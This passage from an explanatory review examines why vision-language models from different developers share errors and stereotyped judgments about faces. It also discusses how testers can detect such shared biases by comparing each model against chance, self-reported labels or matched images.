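GPT-5 then sorted the errors into 12 types, such as miscounting, misreading text or failing to recognize an object. When two models failed on the same question, their errors were of the same type 71% to 76% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems, because a question about how many chairs are in a room is likely to produce counting errors in any model, so two unrelated mistakes would often get the same label. The study also doesn't report how often the types would match by chance. GPT-5 comes from the same developer as one of the tested models, which may have affected its labels.

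Hou and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which questions each model would get wrong, without seeing that model's output. It used the internal values of a small Qwen model that had processed the image and question. Given one question the model had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly, the classifier would identify the incorrectly answered one about 80% of the time. A single classifier for all three models did nearly as well as separate ones, so much of what makes these models fail must lie in the question or in something they share with Qwen.

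*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of agreement between models from different developers. The researchers edited pictures of familiar things, adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three OpenAI models. All five correctly identified and counted the features of the original subjects, but their average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05%. The models gave the familiar answer, such as two legs for the chicken, 75.70% of the time.

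With a rate that high, any two of these models must, on average, have given the same wrong answer to at least 51% of the questions. Comparing them would therefore have missed most of the errors, which the researchers could easily identify because they had edited the pictures themselves. Failing to see small details is only part of the reason the models gave the familiar answer. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, while writing the subject's name on the picture lowered it by two to six points, as one would expect if the models relied on what they had learned about the subject.

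### Errors about people

These studies measure errors in general, and most of their questions do not involve stereotypes. Assuming that a chicken has two legs is similar to assuming that a woman in scrubs is a nurse, but figures for the first kind of error cannot be used as figures for the second.

The best data on shared errors about individual people come from older commercial systems that label facial expressions. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analysed results from Google, Microsoft and Face++ systems. On one set of 15,300 faces, the systems had error rates of 28%, 34% and 39%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 3.8% of the faces, but they were all wrong on 15.2%. On three other sets, all three failed together four to six times as often as would be expected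 if their errors were independent. The researchers had no trouble labelling the faces themselves, so the shared errors were not simply due to unreadable pictures.

Toups and colleagues also found that the overlap can differ between groups of people. Models that diagnose skin conditions were more likely to all be right or all be wrong on pictures of darker skin than on pictures of lighter skin. Dermatologists showed no such difference. If the same happened with vision-language models, comparing them would be less likely to expose an error about a darker-skinned person, even if error rates were equal for both groups.

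The evidence on current models covers their judgments rather than their errors. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026), Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok rated the attractiveness of 102 faces that 2,513 people had also rated. Claude, Gemini and GPT agreed strongly with each other, and all four models gave consistently higher ratings than people did. A tester who compared only those three would see them agree and miss that they all rate faces higher than people do. But higher ratings for everybody are not a bias against a group, and age was the only facial characteristic in the study that predicted all four models' ratings.

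Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, looked more directly at group associations in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL. They used an image generator with ten sliders, each controlling one visual feature of a face, such as glasses or a smile. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model sees two faces that differ in one slider and chooses the one that looks more like the target, such as "trustworthy".
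2. The chosen face becomes the starting point for the next comparison, which changes the next slider.
3. After 2,000 choices in each of ten separate runs, the typical position of each slider shows what the model associates with the target. A position of 0.5 means no preference.

In all four models, the sliders labelled "East Asian" and "Masculine/Receding Hairline" ended up below 0.5 for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking". For "criminal", three of the four models placed the masculine slider well above 0.5, and all four placed the feminine slider below it. The associations often had the same direction, but their strength varied. For "attractive", Gemini moved the East Asian slider down to 0.16, the most extreme result for that bias.

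The models agreed much less about the sliders in general. The rank correlation between two models was as low as 0.30 for faces, and no higher than 0.56. This is another reason not to treat moderate agreement as evidence against a shared bias, because models can disagree about glasses and smiles while disfavouring the same group. However, all four models judged pictures from the same generator, and an automatic procedure named the sliders. If the "East Asian" slider also changed something else, such as the lighting, that could have shifted all four models' judgments in the same direction.

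Two other studies found both similarities and differences between models. *StylisticBias* (2026) edited faces to vary one visual attribute at a time, producing about 25,000 images. A few attributes caused most of the bias, and the pattern was similar across models. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), models differed in their choices involving profession, age and gender, although firefighters, elderly people and young girls were consistently popular.

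None of these studies measures how often two current vision-language models make the same mistake about the same person, or whether this happens more often for some groups. Measuring this would require both models' answers about photographs of people for whom the correct answer, such as their occupation, is known from another source.

### How models come to have the same faults

Web data are the most obvious source that models from different developers share. Several open CLIP models and Stable Diffusion learned from related LAION collections. OpenAI's models and the LAION models learned similar first impressions of faces, even though their training data were collected separately. OpenAI has never published CLIP's training pairs, so outsiders cannot measure how much they overlap with LAION's.

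Models can also share parts. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) lists the vision encoders of six open models. Two LLaVA models use the same CLIP encoder, and Idefics3 uses SigLIP. According to the Qwen Team, Qwen3-VL's encoder started from SigLIP 2, although Zhang describes the Qwen encoders as natively trained. Idefics3 and Qwen3-VL therefore both started from SigLIP-family encoders, which a tester could not tell from the developers' names alone.

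Zhang also blurred the part of each picture that the question was about. Depending on the model and test, this barely affected the model's answer on 40% to 97% of the questions. The blurring tended to have little effect on the same questions across models, with a rank correlation of 0.51 within families and 0.37 between them. Zhang suspects that the contrastive training of the encoders is responsible. But the study doesn't compare these models with ones that lack such encoders, and some questions may be easy to answer without the blurred part.

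Sometimes the shared part is the language model. The vision-language model Llama 3.2 90B is based on the text model Llama 3.1 70B, and on Helm's text questions the two chose the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues found an even closer match between Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, which agreed 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. Models that agree this closely are very unlikely to have been developed independently, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A tester who relied on published information would therefore have treated them as independent.

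One developer's model can also shape another's training data. For example, OpenAI's CLIP was used to filter LAION-400M. A model can even write the data itself. Hou and colleagues had GPT-5 write and edit short hints about images, kept those that led to right answers, and trained a small Qwen model to produce similar ones. If a developer trained a model on captions written by another company's chatbot, the model could learn from a phrase such as "a nurse in a hospital corridor" even when the photograph did not show the person's job.

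Similarities in post-training are harder to document because developers follow broadly the same steps but often keep their instruction data and the answers they reward secret. For example, training that rewards pleasant answers could explain why four chatbots all overrate attractiveness, but researchers cannot establish this from the ratings alone. Cherep and colleagues likewise could not tell whether the associations they found came from the main training run, post-training or the image generator.

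Secrecy makes all these explanations harder to test. Kim and colleagues could include base architecture in their analysis of open models but not in their analysis of Helm, because many developers of commercial models do not publish it. Outsiders are therefore least able to check the independence of the models in the most widely used chatbots.

### Is shared data the cause?

The most direct way to test the effect of shared data is to control what each model learns from. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) did this in *Picking on the Same Person* to study outcome homogenization, in which the same people get a bad result from every system they encounter. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software can try other employers, but this doesn't help if their software rejects the applicant too. Kim and colleagues later simulated hiring with language models that ranked real résumés.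 Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be error.

Bommasani and colleagues measured homogenization as the share of people whom every model fails, divided by the share expected if the failures were independent. On the expression data above, 15.2% divided by 3.8% gives a ratio of 4. They then trained small models on tables of personal data, such as US census records, to predict things like employment and health insurance. Either all the models learned from the same people's records, or each learned from a separate random sample. Accuracy was nearly identical in both conditions, but using the same records generally increased the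 number of people whom every model failed. There were exceptions, and the researchers describe the results as unstable because every model fails so few of the same people.

In an experiment on celebrity photographs, Bommasani and colleagues tested pairs of models, with one model detecting earrings and the other necklaces. Contrary to the prediction, pairs built on the same CLIP model failed on the same people less often than pairs trained from scratch. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up the same quirks because they had learned only from the celebrity pictures, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others. If so, data still explain the overlap, but a shared encoder can reduce it when the alternative is a small shared dataset, a choice few current developers face.

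An earlier study of 82 image classifiers, *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), supports the idea that different training leads to different errors. It compared a standard model, ResNet-50, with models that differed from it to increasing degrees, from only a different random starting point to a different architecture, training method or dataset. The more the training differed, the more often exactly one of the two models was right. Most comparisons used models of similar accuracy, so differences in accuracy do not explain this.

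Combining different models could improve accuracy considerably. In one study, ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of the pictures correctly and ALIGN, a contrastive model trained on web data, classified 75.5% correctly. Together they reached 83.4%. When a CLIP model was paired with ResNet-50, CLIP was better with man-made objects and ResNet-50 with nature. But the models with the least similar errors tended to differ in both dataset and training method, so the study doesn't show that different data alone produced the benefit. It also predates current chatbots, nearly all of which learn from large web collections.

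In the most recent of these studies, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 open text models 529 questions that require a rough estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest. All 15 shared a bias toward overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones.

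Combining different models still helped a little. A mixed team of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each one. But no mixed team was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

This seems to conflict with the results of Bugaud and of Kim and colleagues, where family or company did matter, but the conflict may be small. Kim and colleagues could detect a difference of a few percentage points because they had hundreds of models, and 15 models may be too few to do that. Bugaud's families also contained near-copies. In all three studies, models from different families or companies had much in common.

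The estimation study does not rule out shared training data either. If every model family learned from much the same web pages, models' errors would be correlated both within and across families. Fortuna and Bertalanič list shared data as one possible cause of the overlap in errors, along with features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key. They found that answer-key mistakes could explain only a small part of the overlap, but they could not separate the effects of shared data from those of the questions.

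The experiments therefore support only the claim that training on the same data can make models fail on the same cases. It is unknown how much of the overlap in errors between today's vision-language models this explains. Even the census experiment doesn't test the kind of sharing that matters for bias about people, because its separate samples came from the same population. A more relevant experiment would rebalance the captions so that "nurse" is equally common for women and men, then test whether comparing a model trained on them with a model trained on ordinary captions reveals the second model's mistakes.

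## How can a bias that all the models share be detected?

To find a bias that all the compared models share, a tester has to compare each model with something outside the group. For some questions, this can be the right answer, which the tester gets from the photograph or the person in it. A photograph can't show which of two people is more competent, but a tester can still work out how an unbiased model would behave when asked. Lehr and colleagues did this in 13 experiments, published in August 2026, in which four chatbots made nearly 8,000 choices between pairs of faces.

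### Four models and the competent-looking face

The faces came from earlier research in which psychologists collected people's ratings of many faces and used statistics to find which features of shape and texture go with a rating of "competent". The psychologists then altered computer-generated faces to show more or less of those features.

Lehr and colleagues used ten of these faces. They made three pairs from the versions of each face, with the two versions 2, 4 or 6 standard deviations apart on the competence features. Each model judged each of the 30 pairs 20 times. It had to pick the more competent face ten times and the more incompetent face ten times, and each face came first in five of each ten trials.

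This counterbalancing cancels response patterns unrelated to competence. A model that always picks the first face will favour the competent-looking one half the time. A model that picks the same face whatever the question will call that face "competent" ten times and "incompetent" ten times, so only half of its answers will match the stereotype.

The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the answer that the human ratings predict.

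| Model | All pairs | 6 SD apart | 4 SD apart | 2 SD apart | Consequential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 | 70.0 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 94.3 | 100 | 99.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0 | 92.5 | 96.0 | 78.5 | 89.4 |

For the last column, the models recommended whom to hire as president of a large university, whose technology startup to invest in, and who should manage a retirement portfolio. All three newer models relied on the face more than GPT-4o did. With the most similar faces, GPT-4o recommended the competent-looking person 48.3% of the time, no different from chance, while GPT-5 did so 91.1% of the time.

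Each model made 600 competence judgments, but of only ten faces, so they are weaker evidence than judgments of 600 different faces would be. The paper's significance tests count every answer separately. But when the two versions were furthest apart, GPT-5 and Gemini gave the predicted answer every time for all ten faces. If each face were equally likely to match the prediction or not, all ten would match about once in a thousand tries.

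The four models could also have seen these published faces in training, together with their ratings. Lehr and colleagues think this is unlikely. GPT-4o recognized the faces as computer-generated but never named their source. It also chose less consistently when two faces were similar, which would not be expected if it had memorized each one. In another experiment, it had to choose the more trustworthy of two rhesus macaques, and 66% of the time it chose the one that people had rated as nicer. The monkey pictures had appeared in only one earlier paper, which did not measure trustworthiness.

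### How the models compare with people

People had rated the faces one at a time on a nine-point scale, so Lehr and colleagues had to estimate how people would choose between pairs. They used a method based on Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, which assumes that impressions of a face vary randomly around an average. In its common form, the share of people who would choose face $A$ over face $B$ is

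$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is a face's average rating, $\sigma$ is the spread of its ratings, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability.

The estimate for people was 62.7%, far below the estimate for any of the models. It corresponds to an average difference of about a third of the combined spread. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the models amplify the human bias, but they call the comparison a demonstration rather than a precise measurement.

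Part of the difference could arise because the human figure combines many people who disagree, while each model's figure comes from one model answering repeatedly. A program that always gave the most popular human answer would score close to 100%, even if most people had only a slight preference.

### Limits of the face experiments

The models had to choose one of the two faces, which may have exaggerated a slight preference. In a follow-up, GPT-4o scored each face separately on a nine-point scale and still rated the competent-looking ones higher, so the forced choice did not create the preference.

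The prompt is a bigger problem, because its instruction to rely on instinct when uncertain discourages the best answer, which is that a face does not show competence. The rates therefore show which way the models lean when pressed to judge, but not how often they would judge a stranger's face in ordinary use. Similarly, when Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster, it chose the less trustworthy-looking one 68.7% of the time. That figure excludes the questions GPT-4o refused to answer.

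Some of the preference for "competence" could be a preference for men, because earlier research with people found that competent-looking faces also look more masculine.

The first author, Steven Lehr, lists his affiliation as Cangrade, a company that sells employers AI-based résumé screening, skills tests and video interviews. Cangrade's *Leadership Team* page lists him as a founder and science consultant. The study calls using language models to select job candidates reckless. That claim could steer employers from general chatbots towards specialist products like Cangrade's, or make them warier of all AI in hiring. The raw data and transcripts are public, so other researchers can check the results without relying on the company.

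### Why comparing the models would miss this bias

When the faces were furthest apart, GPT-5 and Gemini each gave the predicted answer in all 200 trials, so a tester who compared only their answers would have found no difference to flag.

Suppose three models each judge 100 pairs and each pick the competent-looking face 90 times. An audit that compares their rates finds no difference. If the models choose independently, all three agree on about 73 pairs, nearly always in favour of the competent-looking face. A majority vote favours that face in about 97 pairs, so combining the models strengthens the bias. Giving each model family one vote does not help if every family has the same preference.

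Comparing each model with chance reveals the bias. The faces contain no evidence of competence, so an unbiased model that has to choose should pick the competent-looking face about 50 times out of 100, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 5$. A result of 90 is eight standard deviations too high. All three models fail this test, and because each is tested separately, their similarity to one another does not hide the bias.

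The 50% baseline is correct only if the faces contain no evidence of competence. With photographs of real people, a critic could argue that looks predict competence very slightly. A model that maximized its accuracy would then choose the competent-looking face every time, even if that face were the right choice in just 51% of pairs. Lehr and colleagues cite research that such judgments have little or no basis in reality, but computer-generated faces rule out the objection, since there is no person whose competence the model could predict. They also make the experiment less like real hiring.

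### Checking visible facts and identity

The baseline of no preference does not suit questions that have a correct answer. If a model says a nurse's blue scrubs are green, people can look at the photograph and correct it. Annotators are a good reference for visible facts if several look at each picture and the tester reports how often they disagree.

A model's answers can pass a check against the image and still be biased. *Bias in the Picture* tested models on 1,343 pairs of news images and questions, and found that answers more faithful to the image were not necessarily less biased. For example, a model might describe a woman's clothes and surroundings accurately and then add a stereotype about her job.

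Annotators' labels are a poor reference for a person's identity, because annotators have to guess it from appearance, as the model does. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduces FHIBE, a Sony AI benchmark in which the pictured people reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who consented to the use of their pictures for testing AI and were paid.

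Self-reported labels can reveal an error that every model and every annotator makes. In the FHIBE tests, CLIP often got the gender wrong when someone's hairstyle did not fit the stereotype, as with a long-haired person who uses "he/him". If the label had come from an annotator who also judged by hair, rather than from the person's own pronouns, the benchmark would have counted CLIP's wrong answer as correct.

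CLIP also gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he/him" but 38% of those who use "she/her". BLIP-2, an older generative model, got pronouns wrong about five times as often for people who use "she/her" as for people who use "he/him".

FHIBE can also help with questions that a picture can't answer. When Xiang and colleagues asked BLIP-2 what crimes a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he/him". The benchmark has no correct answer to this question, because any accusation is unwarranted, but its labels let a tester see who is accused without guessing anyone's ancestry.

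Even a reliable label does not explain why accuracy differs between groups. Software that detects people in pictures was more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on another collection, FACET. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to other features of the pictures, such as pose and how much of the body is visible. For one detector, the skin-tone gap in FHIBE was no longer statistically significant among pictures that showed most of the body.

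Self-reported data are expensive. The team collected 28,703 images to obtain the 10,318 it published. This cost nearly $308,500, plus about $450,000 for quality checks, legal services and a data platform, or roughly $74 per published image, excluding the researchers' time.

Even so, many groups are far too small for measuring a modest gap. Dividing the images by age group, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, and at least half of them have nine or fewer images. The people also tend to stand close to the camera and near the centre of the frame, and many models did better on FHIBE than on pictures from the web. Error rates on FHIBE may therefore be lower than in everyday use.

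To check whether the woman in the hospital corridor is a nurse, a tester would need to know her stated occupation, because no one can tell it from her pronouns and ancestry. A test set would therefore need pictures of people who have stated their occupation, with enough male nurses and female doctors to count the errors on each group.

### When people share the bias

If a question has no visible answer, a tester might treat the answer most people give as correct. In the competence test, Gemini, which gave the predicted answer 95.7% of the time, would then score almost perfectly, while an unbiased model would score no better than chance.

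Asking more people makes this worse. If each person independently has a 62.7% chance of choosing the competent-looking face, a majority of 101 people would choose it more than 99% of the time. The majority label would not show that more than a third of individual choices were for the other face, so a mild prejudice would look like a settled fact.

Serious consequences do not necessarily make people more careful. Jaeger, Todorov and colleagues (2020) found in *Can we reduce facial biases?* that how trustworthy a face looks has a persistent effect on people's sentencing decisions. People are also quite confident in their judgments of faces but often wrong, according to the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs in Caltech's *How Do You Study Facial Bias Without Bias?* A tester who kept only the labels that annotators felt sure about could therefore still keep prejudiced ones.

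Lehr and colleagues also used human ratings, but they used them to predict which preference a biased model would show, and treated showing no preference as correct. Wolfe and colleagues similarly treated CLIP's agreement with human ratings of trustworthiness as a sign of bias.

This approach can find only the preferences that researchers think to test. If all the models favoured people photographed in warm light, a test of competence features would miss this preference, because both faces in a pair have the same lighting. *StylisticBias* tests 50 changes to each face, so it can find preferences that a test of one trait would miss, but it is still limited to those 50 changes.

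### What matched images can and cannot find

Matched images that differ only in one attribute of the person provide a similar baseline for differences between groups. If two versions of a photograph of a doctor differ only in the doctor's gender, an unbiased model should be equally likely to say "nurse" for both, so the expected gap is zero.

Subtracting one model's gap from another's removes the shared bias ($s$ in the earlier formula), but comparing each gap with zero leaves it in. The comparison with zero therefore works even if the models are not independent. If a tester unknowingly used three copies of one model, the second and third would add no information about other models, but each copy would still show the full gap.

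The test also detects stereotypes that a model applies consistently, which the consistency floor misses. A model that always outputs "nurse" for the woman and "doctor" for the man has the largest possible gap.

Once each model's gap has been measured, comparing the models can still show how common the bias is and how much its size varies. In *StylisticBias*, the models differed less in which visual features affected them than in how strongly. Larger models were generally affected less, but by much the same features. Testing each model separately shows that the smaller and larger models have the same bias in different strengths, whereas a tester who looked only at the differences between them might conclude that only the smaller models have a problem.

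Comparing matched images doesn't reveal mistakes that affect both versions equally. If a model calls everybody in scrubs a nurse, changing a doctor's gender doesn't change its answer, so the gap is zero even though the model is wrong about every doctor in scrubs. To find this error, the tester needs to know each person's real occupation. The comparison also doesn't reveal unwarranted inferences that a model makes about everybody, so the tester has to count those separately.

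The wording of the prompt can also create a gap that looks like a shared bias. Chen and colleagues showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person they would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. The prompt told the models to imitate the snap judgments most people would make from someone's looks, including stereotyped ones.

A model that has learned a stereotype but would not normally apply it could give the same answer to this question as a model that normally does. Since every model received the same instruction, the prompt could make all of them lean the same way. The models' preference for women in this test is therefore weaker evidence of bias than a similar result from an ordinary request would be.

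Adding more models does not fix a fault in the prompt, so the tester needs to repeat the test with the same pictures and different instructions. These should include one that calls for a practical decision and one that allows the answer "the picture does not show this". If removing the request for society's view makes the gap disappear, that request probably produced it. The recommendations about hiring and investment in the Lehr study are more convincing in this respect, because they came from prompts about what the user should do, not what other people would think.

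### Do personality ratings rest on visible evidence?

A tester can also check whether a model noticed the behaviour that would support its judgment. Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this for 27 models in *Perception or Prejudice*, using MM-OCEAN, a benchmark of 1,104 videos of people speaking to a camera for about 15 seconds.

The models had three tasks:

1. Rate the speaker on five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), each on a five-level scale from very low to very high.
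2. Explain the ratings by citing what the speaker did.
3. Answer multiple-choice questions about the speaker's behaviour, such as when an expression changed or what the mouth was doing at a particular moment.

A language model drafted the list of behaviours behind the questions, and 24 trained annotators checked it. They accepted 78.2% of the entries, corrected 14.6% and deleted 5.9%. Kang and colleagues also gave two models the questions without the videos, and dropped any question that both answered correctly.

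The main measure is the prejudice rate, which is calculated only on the videos for which a model got at least three of the five trait ratings right. It is the share of those videos for which the model answered fewer than half of the behaviour questions correctly. The average over the 27 models was 51%. The table shows six of the models, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Correct ratings | Correct behaviour answers | Prejudice rate |
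|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.3 | 70.6 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 55.7 | 57.0 | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 40.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.9 | 36.6 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 31.9 | 69.7 |

GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick were almost equally accurate in their ratings, but GPT-5.5 was much better at the behaviour questions about what the speakers did. Comparing only the accuracy of their ratings would miss this difference.

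A stricter score requires correct ratings, a good explanation and correct behaviour answers for the same video. The average was 10.4%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 33.5%. GPT-4o-mini graded the explanations. It scored the two models from its own family about one point higher on a ten-point scale than judges from two other developers did, though the overall ranking of the models hardly changed.

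The name "prejudice rate" overstates what the measure captures. The "correct" ratings are the first impressions of crowdworkers who watched the videos, not the results of personality tests taken by the speakers. If the crowdworkers thought that people with a certain kind of face were less conscientious, a model with the same bias would score better for it.

The behaviour questions do not fully solve this problem. A language model received the crowd's ratings and had to write reference explanations linking them to observed behaviour. If a rating came from prejudice, the explanation could still cite a gesture that seemed to justify it. A model being tested could then give the biased rating, cite the same gesture, answer the behaviour questions and pass every part of the test.

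Some of the correct ratings are also likely to be lucky guesses. "Medium" is the right answer for 47.5% of the ratings, so a program that always answered "medium" would be more accurate than eight of the 27 models. When a model guesses a rating correctly but fails the behaviour questions, the result counts towards the prejudice rate, even if prejudice about the speaker played no part.

The rate also depends heavily on how well a model perceives what is in the video. If a model's ratings had no connection with its behaviour answers, its prejudice rate would be the share of videos on which it fails the behaviour questions. On the hardest questions, the models averaged 30.7% for identifying what is happening in a small region of the picture and 34.6% for identifying when a brief facial expression occurs. Guessing would score 16.7%. A model could detect that somebody is smiling and leaning forward,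 use this in its rating, and still fail to identify the exact second of the smile. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a high rate may partly reflect the choice of questions.

The benchmark is therefore good evidence that many models cannot identify the details that might support their ratings, but weaker evidence that they judged the speakers by stereotypes. The study breaks its results down by model, trait and type of question, not by the speakers' gender or race, so it does not show whether unsupported ratings are more common for some groups.

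Editing the videos would test this more directly. A researcher could replace a speaker's face while keeping the words, voice and movements, then keep the face and change the behaviour. If the personality ratings changed with the face but not with the behaviour, the model would be judging by appearance. This test would work on one model at a time, without requiring anybody to decide what the speaker's personality really is.
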